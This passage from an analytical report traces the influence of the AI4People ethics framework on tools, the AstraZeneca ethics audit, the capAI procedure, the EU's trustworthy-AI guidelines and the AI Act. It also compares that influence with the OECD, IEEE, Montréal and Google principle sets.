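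Morley and colleagues suggest that so many tools address explicability because it looks like a problem that mathematics can solve, and because people expect it to help with the other four principles. They doubt that the statistical methods give the people affected a meaningful explanation. They also found that the tools protect individuals more than groups or society, and that many are hard to use. The last finding supports Mittelstadt's complaint about the lack of proven methods, since a tool that developers can't easily use is unlikely to change their work.

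The five principles organise the grid and show the gap under beneficence. But Morley and colleagues say that another set of principles would have served as well, and the requirements that connect the principles to the tools come from the EU guidelines. The sorting is also loose, with audits and redress under justice even though AI4People places accountability under explicability.

*The Third Moment of AI Ethics* describes a later tool based on this typology. Its developers kept the original categories, removed methods that were no longer available, and added newer ones, along with information about the ethical theories behind the methods. The five principles therefore still help to structure a tool six years later, though the fifth has become "explainability", a narrower term that leaves out accountability. The tool uses the framework rather than just citing it as background, but this doesn't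 show that any developer has built a different system as a result.

### The AstraZeneca audit

In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed AstraZeneca, a large pharmaceutical company, for 12 months as it audited its use of AI. They joined its weekly meetings and interviewed 18 people. They disclose, as a possible source of bias, that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

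In November 2020 AstraZeneca published its own principles, which require AI to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. A compliance document broke these down into more specific commitments, such as using inclusive datasets. In late 2021 an outside firm examined how the company governed AI in general and looked at selected projects in depth. The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours.

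Many of the difficulties were organisational. Staff disagreed about what counted as AI, and one manager insisted that his team did only "large scale analytics". AstraZeneca dealt with this by listing examples of what the rules covered, such as an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, and what they excluded, such as an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. Research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial or contractual risks. Neither the company nor the auditors could fully see how outside suppliers had trained their systems. Staff in some parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document when the audit took place.

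The audit had some effect on the organisation. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because they knew the audit was coming, and business areas had a reason to set up procedures they could show the auditors. It is unknown whether the audit improved any AI system, because the auditors did not review source code, datasets or model outputs, and Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure effects on the systems' behaviour.

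Mökander and Floridi cite the five AI4People principles only as background, describing them as the values on which guidelines tend to converge. The auditors worked from AstraZeneca's own list, which overlaps with the AI4People principles, especially on fairness and explanation. According to the study, AstraZeneca developed its list through internal workshops and consultations with outside experts, so the overlap doesn't show that the company took its principles from AI4People. The case does show that a company can turn such principles into audit questions, at considerable cost.

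### The capAI procedure

*capAI* (Floridi, Holweg and colleagues, 2022) offers a more detailed procedure for companies that would have to comply with the EU's then-proposed AI Act. Its internal protocol has 40 items and covers a system from design to retirement. Each item specifies who should answer it and what evidence to provide. For instance, a project manager lists the risks found when assessing a model for fairness, explainability and robustness, and a data scientist reports how the model performs on extreme values and on protected attributes, such as race or sex. The company must also set up a complaints process.

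Unlike the AstraZeneca audit, *capAI* calls for technical test results. A company that followed it carefully would probably find some faults that interviews about procedures would miss.

The five principles have a small role in the protocol. They appear in the introduction as the common ground of AI guidelines, but none of the 40 items covers all five. The first item is whether the organisation has defined its own values, and later items are about whether the system meets them. A company whose values left out autonomy could complete these items without considering it. This is awkward because the introduction includes a warning against "ethics shopping", where an organisation picks principles that suit what it already does. The AI Act limits this freedom to choose principles for high-risk systems, but companies may also use the protocol voluntarily for low-risk ones.

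There is little evidence of uptake. The information site artificialintelligenceact.eu says that firms are helping to validate the procedure but gives no results. A 2026 law article, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, calls it a proposed framework. Floridi co-wrote the procedure, the typology and the AstraZeneca study, so none of the three is independent evidence that others find the principles useful.

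### Evidence that an audit changes a system

To find out whether an audit improves an AI system, researchers would have to measure the system before and after the audit. For a bank's loan software, they could compare approval rates for similar applicants from different groups, and record how many wrong rejections the bank corrects after complaints. They would also need a comparison group, because the bank might have improved the software without the audit. A company with many AI systems could audit them in random order and compare those already audited with those still waiting.

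In the AstraZeneca case, teams started preparing before the auditors arrived, so the measurements would have to begin before the company announced the audit. Teams still waiting to be audited might also improve their systems, which would make the audit look less effective than it was. Mökander and Floridi warn that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so researchers should include some outcomes that the auditors don't use to judge the teams. Where staff make the final decision, as in Buijsman's examples, the outcomes should include those decisions as well as the software's accuracy.

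This would test auditing in general. To test the five principles, the company would have to audit some systems against them and others against its own values or the legal requirements alone. The principles would have made a difference if auditors using them found faults that the other audits missed, such as staff being unable to overrule the software, and the company then fixed those faults.

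## Influence on policy compared with other principle sets of 2018–2019

The AI4People framework had its clearest effect on policy within a month of publication. In June 2018, the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, and asked it to write ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out on 18 December 2018, 22 days after the AI4People article, with the same five principles under the same names. The final guidelines of April 2019 keep only four. The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions the guidelines but not AI4People.

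### The draft and final guidelines

The expert group credited AI4People in the first chapter of its draft, which summarises how the project arrived at the five principles and sets them out as "proposed and justified by the abovementioned project". Footnotes credit the article with the term "explicability" and with the idea that being environmentally friendly is a stronger demand than being sustainable.

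The group changed some of the content, however. It presents the principles as following from fundamental rights in EU law, whereas Floridi and colleagues had started from bioethics. It sums up explicability as "Operate transparently" and adds that developers should disclose their intentions. The draft mentions accountability under autonomy, justice and explicability, whereas the AI4People article treats it as half of explicability.

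The final guidelines have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The first three are close to AI4People's autonomy, non-maleficence and justice. Beneficence is no longer a principle, but part of it remains in the practical requirements. The draft had ten of these, none of them about well-being, while the final version has seven, including "societal and environmental well-being" (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). AI4People is also credited less prominently, in a footnote, and the main text now builds on the nine principles of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies.

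Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group, describes these changes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). She names beneficence as one of the group's most controversial points, along with the risks of a future AI that could match humans at any intellectual task. The opposing sides often did not match the division between industry, academia and civil society. The group had to adopt the text by consensus if possible, which made it hard to keep a principle that some members firmly opposed.

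Smuha doesn't report the arguments on either side. One likely objection is that a duty to do good is hard to apply to harmless products such as video games. The draft also defined beneficence so broadly, even including "wealth maximization", that the principle would have ruled out very little.

The public consultation, which drew more than 500 comments, may also have contributed. Many commenters complained that the draft confused ethics with law, so the group had a small team of lawyers separate the legal duties in the text from the ethical ones. This work may have made beneficence seem out of place, because fundamental rights support a principle against harm or discrimination more directly than a general duty on companies to do good.

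### Influence or shared membership

Four of the 13 AI4People authors sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI: Luciano Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi. A fifth author, Patrice Chazerand, worked for Digital Europe, whose director was also a member. The two projects overlapped for several months in 2018. The article and the group's draft ethics guidelines could therefore have come from the same discussions, in which case the article itself may have had little effect.

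Palladino provides some evidence for this reading in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*. He compared the careers and affiliations of all 52 members and found that shared organisations linked 29 of them in a single network. Several had co-written or signed the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Asilomar principles or the AI4People article. He also analysed what 40 of the members had written about AI, using texts from before the group existed where possible. Twenty-three of them mentioned transparency, 21 privacy and 15 explicability. He concludes that the group contained an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs and a policy aim.

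This makes it likely that much of the guidelines' content would have been included without AI4People. But a shared affiliation shows only that two people could have influenced each other. Transcripts of the group's meetings are not public, so Palladino could not trace who proposed what. He also coded concepts by hand, and the 15 members he lists under explicability may not have used that word.

Shared membership explains how the framework reached the group so quickly, but members could have arranged the same general ideas in many ways other than the draft's five headings. The European Group's list, for example, has nine principles and includes neither beneficence nor explicability. One of Palladino's clusters, with 11 members, consisted mostly of people from the IEEE, yet the draft follows AI4People's structure rather than the IEEE's. The framework clearly shaped the draft, even if some of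 its own authors brought it to the group.

The case for AI4People's influence is weaker for the final text. According to Smuha, the group's first theoretical input was the European Group's statement, which a representative presented at the first meeting in June 2018. She mentions AI4People only in a footnote, as one of several non-governmental initiatives. The European Commission welcomed the guidelines in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) and said they build in particular on the work of the European Group and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The European Group's statement is also one of AI4People's six sources, so the guidelines and AI4People would resemble each other somewhat even without direct influence. The most distinctive thing the final guidelines took from AI4People is explicability, a term Floridi and colleagues do not quote from any of their sources.

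Floridi wrote in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* in May 2019 that AI4People's research had informed the guidelines' principles, and the draft supports this. He disclosed that he was a member of the group. He conceded that the guidelines were "not very original or innovative", but thought it would have been worrying if they were, after more than half a century of discussion.

A seat on the group did not guarantee influence. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that Google's representative proposed copying part of its own ethics guidelines into the text, and that other members refused. One of them, Sabine Köszegi, said the guidelines themselves were fine but people objected to what Google did in practice. AI4People may have been more acceptable partly because it came from academics, though it was not fully independent of the industry.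 Floridi's laboratory at Oxford had funding from Google and Microsoft, but he told EUobserver that funders had no influence on his research or advice.

### Oxford's case for wider influence

The strongest claims for influence come from Floridi's own university, Oxford. It described the effects of his research in *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a case study for the UK's 2021 research assessment, which partly determines universities' public funding. The case study credits Floridi's work with influencing the European Commission, British policy, the Vatican, Microsoft and the consultancy Ernst & Young.

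For the EU, the case study cites two pages of the final guidelines that refer to Floridi. This is solid evidence that the group used his work, but it doesn't show how much the work mattered. For the UK, the main evidence is a letter from Lord Clement-Jones, who says that Floridi's work has "had a major impact" on government, business and academia. Clement-Jones had chaired the House of Lords committee whose report was one of AI4People's six sources, and had written an article with Floridi in 2019, so he was well placed to know about Floridi's influence but was not a detached observer.

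Much of the remaining evidence concerns Floridi's work as an adviser rather than the AI4People article. He sat on the board of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and on an ethics board for the National Health Service's contact-tracing app, and he wrote the foreword to a Microsoft book. The president of the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life credits him with helping to bring about the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which Microsoft and IBM signed in February 2020. But the *Rome Call* has six principles of its own (transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy), so while it supports the claim that Floridi was influential, it does little to show that AI4People's five principles were.

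### What reached the AI Act

The Commission drew on the guidelines in stages as it developed the AI Act. In a 2020 white paper, it noted that existing law covered most of the seven requirements, and it proposed new duties only for high-risk systems. EUobserver reports that the Commission used five of the seven in its 2021 proposal for the Act and left out environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act". That requirement had partly replaced the principle of beneficence, which had been dropped earlier.

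The final Act brings well-being back, but only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law without creating duties. Recital 27 lists all seven requirements, calls them "non-binding ethical principles" and encourages their use in voluntary codes of conduct. It does not list the guidelines' four principles, which were the part closest to AI4People. It also splits explicability, placing "explainability" under transparency and listing accountability separately.

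Some of the binding articles do resemble the framework. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can override or stop them, much as a pilot can override the autopilot in AI4People's account of autonomy. People affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations", while AI4People's fourth recommendation calls for a "factual, direct, and clear explanation". However, both ideas could have come from the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, which already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions and to meaningful information about the logic behind them.

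### Three recommendations and what the EU built

AI4People's recommendations are easier than its principles to compare with later policy, because several call for specific institutions. Three have fairly close counterparts in the EU, though each idea also had other sources.

The ninth recommendation is to create a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products, perhaps similar to the European Medicines Agency. In 2024 the Commission set up the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Office's power to fine the companies that provide these models began in August 2026. Unlike the medicines agency, the AI Office is part of the Commission and doesn't assess products before they go on sale. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

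The AI Office can draw on the AI Act's scientific panel of outside experts. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel has 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms and cover subjects such as risk assessment and cyber offence. The European Commission lists Raja Chatila among them, so at least one AI4People author still has a formal advisory role. Nicola Palladino, who had studied the earlier expert group, has joined the Act's advisory forum, according to the Digital Constitutionalism Network.

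The same recommendation calls for monitoring AI systems after release, as is done for medicines, with duties to report problems. The Act includes both for high-risk systems. But such monitoring was already common in EU product law, and in February 2017, a year before AI4People began, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider an agency for robotics and AI.

The tenth recommendation is to create a European observatory that would follow developments, host debate, collect literature and issue guidance. The Commission launched AI Watch, a monitoring service, in December 2018, only weeks after the article, so planning must have started earlier. The European AI Alliance, an online forum for public debate, had opened that summer. In October 2025 the Commission announced another observatory, to track AI trends and their effects on particular industries. The EU has provided most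 of what AI4People recommended, though spread over several bodies.

The sixteenth recommendation is financial support for "lawfully de-regulated special zones" where developers can test AI. AI4People's models were Japanese special zones and test roads for vehicles. The closest counterpart in the Act is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a system under an authority's supervision. British financial regulators had run one since 2016. The Act, as adopted in 2024, gave every member state until August 2026 to have at least one in operation, and in late 2025 the Commission proposed adding one at EU level. The Act's sandboxes are stricter than the zones AI4People had in mind. Companies remain liable for any damage they cause, although authorities do not fine those that follow their guidance in good faith.

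None of these similarities shows that the EU was following AI4People. An official document that cited the recommendation when proposing the institution would be much better evidence, as the expert group's draft is for the principles.

### Other principle sets

The OECD's AI principles of May 2019 have a much stronger claim to influence on governments. Smuha reports that 42 countries adopted them, and that a month later the G20, including China and Russia, expressed support for principles drawn from them. The OECD has since updated its principles, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

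Floridi and Cowls believe that AI4People influenced the OECD's principles through the EU guidelines. Smuha notes that some experts sat on both the EU and OECD expert groups, that the Commission was a member of the OECD's group, and that both texts use the phrase "trustworthy AI". But the OECD's experts met from September 2018 to February 2019, before the final EU guidelines appeared, so any influence from the EU text probably came through the December draft or the shared members. The OECD's principles include well-being, transparency and accountability, but they do not use AI4People's combined principle of explicability.

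Published assessments cover only parts of this comparison, and there does not seem to be a published ranking of all six sets, so the comparison in the table below is this report's own. Smuha considers the EU guidelines more concrete and demanding than the OECD's principles, for example because they require some systems to be auditable. Palladino found references to the guidelines in more than 12 national and international policy documents from 2019 and 2020, and found that policies at AXA, IBM and SAP endorse or mention them. Neither tries to measure AI4People's separate effect.

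| Principle set | Who adopted it | Traces in law or standards | Revised? | Standing in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4People framework (2018) | Its own scientific committee | The EU guidelines, by name | No, though the project has published later reports | Mainly an academic reference |
| EU guidelines (2019) | The expert group, with the Commission's support | Recitals of the AI Act | Checklist revised in 2020 | Voluntary companion to the Act |
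| OECD principles (2019) | 42 countries at first | The Act's definition of AI; the G20 principles | Yes, most recently in 2024 | Leading intergovernmental set |
| *Ethically Aligned Design* (IEEE) | The IEEE | The IEEE 7000 series of technical standards | Drafts in 2016 and 2017, full edition in 2019 | Continues mainly through the standards |
| Montréal Declaration | People and organisations that sign it | No clear trace in binding law | Final version in December 2018 | Voluntary declaration |
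| Google's AI Principles (2018) | Google | No clear trace in binding law | Yes, in 2025 | Current company policy |

On this evidence, the OECD principles and the EU guidelines have had the most influence on policy. Both came from bodies with direct access to governments, and that access helped more than the wording of the principles. The OECD could ask its member states to adopt a text, and the Commission could refer to the guidelines in the laws it proposed. AI4People had to rely on other bodies to take up its ideas.

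The IEEE is a better comparison for AI4People because neither can make law. Engineers connected with *Ethically Aligned Design* later wrote technical standards, including IEEE 7000, published in 2021, which sets out a process for considering ethical values in system design. A company can adopt this process and check whether it has followed it. AI4People recommended metrics for trustworthiness and a certification scheme, but it has no comparable standard. Its influence on EU policy came earlier and is easier to document, though the IEEE has probably influenced engineering more.

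The Montréal Declaration and AI4People, both voluntary, are more evenly matched. The public had a larger role in drafting the declaration, but AI4People has the clearer link to an official text.

Google's principles took effect immediately, but only within the company. In 2018 Google listed uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that list in February 2025 without needing any government's approval, whereas the EU would have to amend the AI Act to lift its ban on certain uses of AI.
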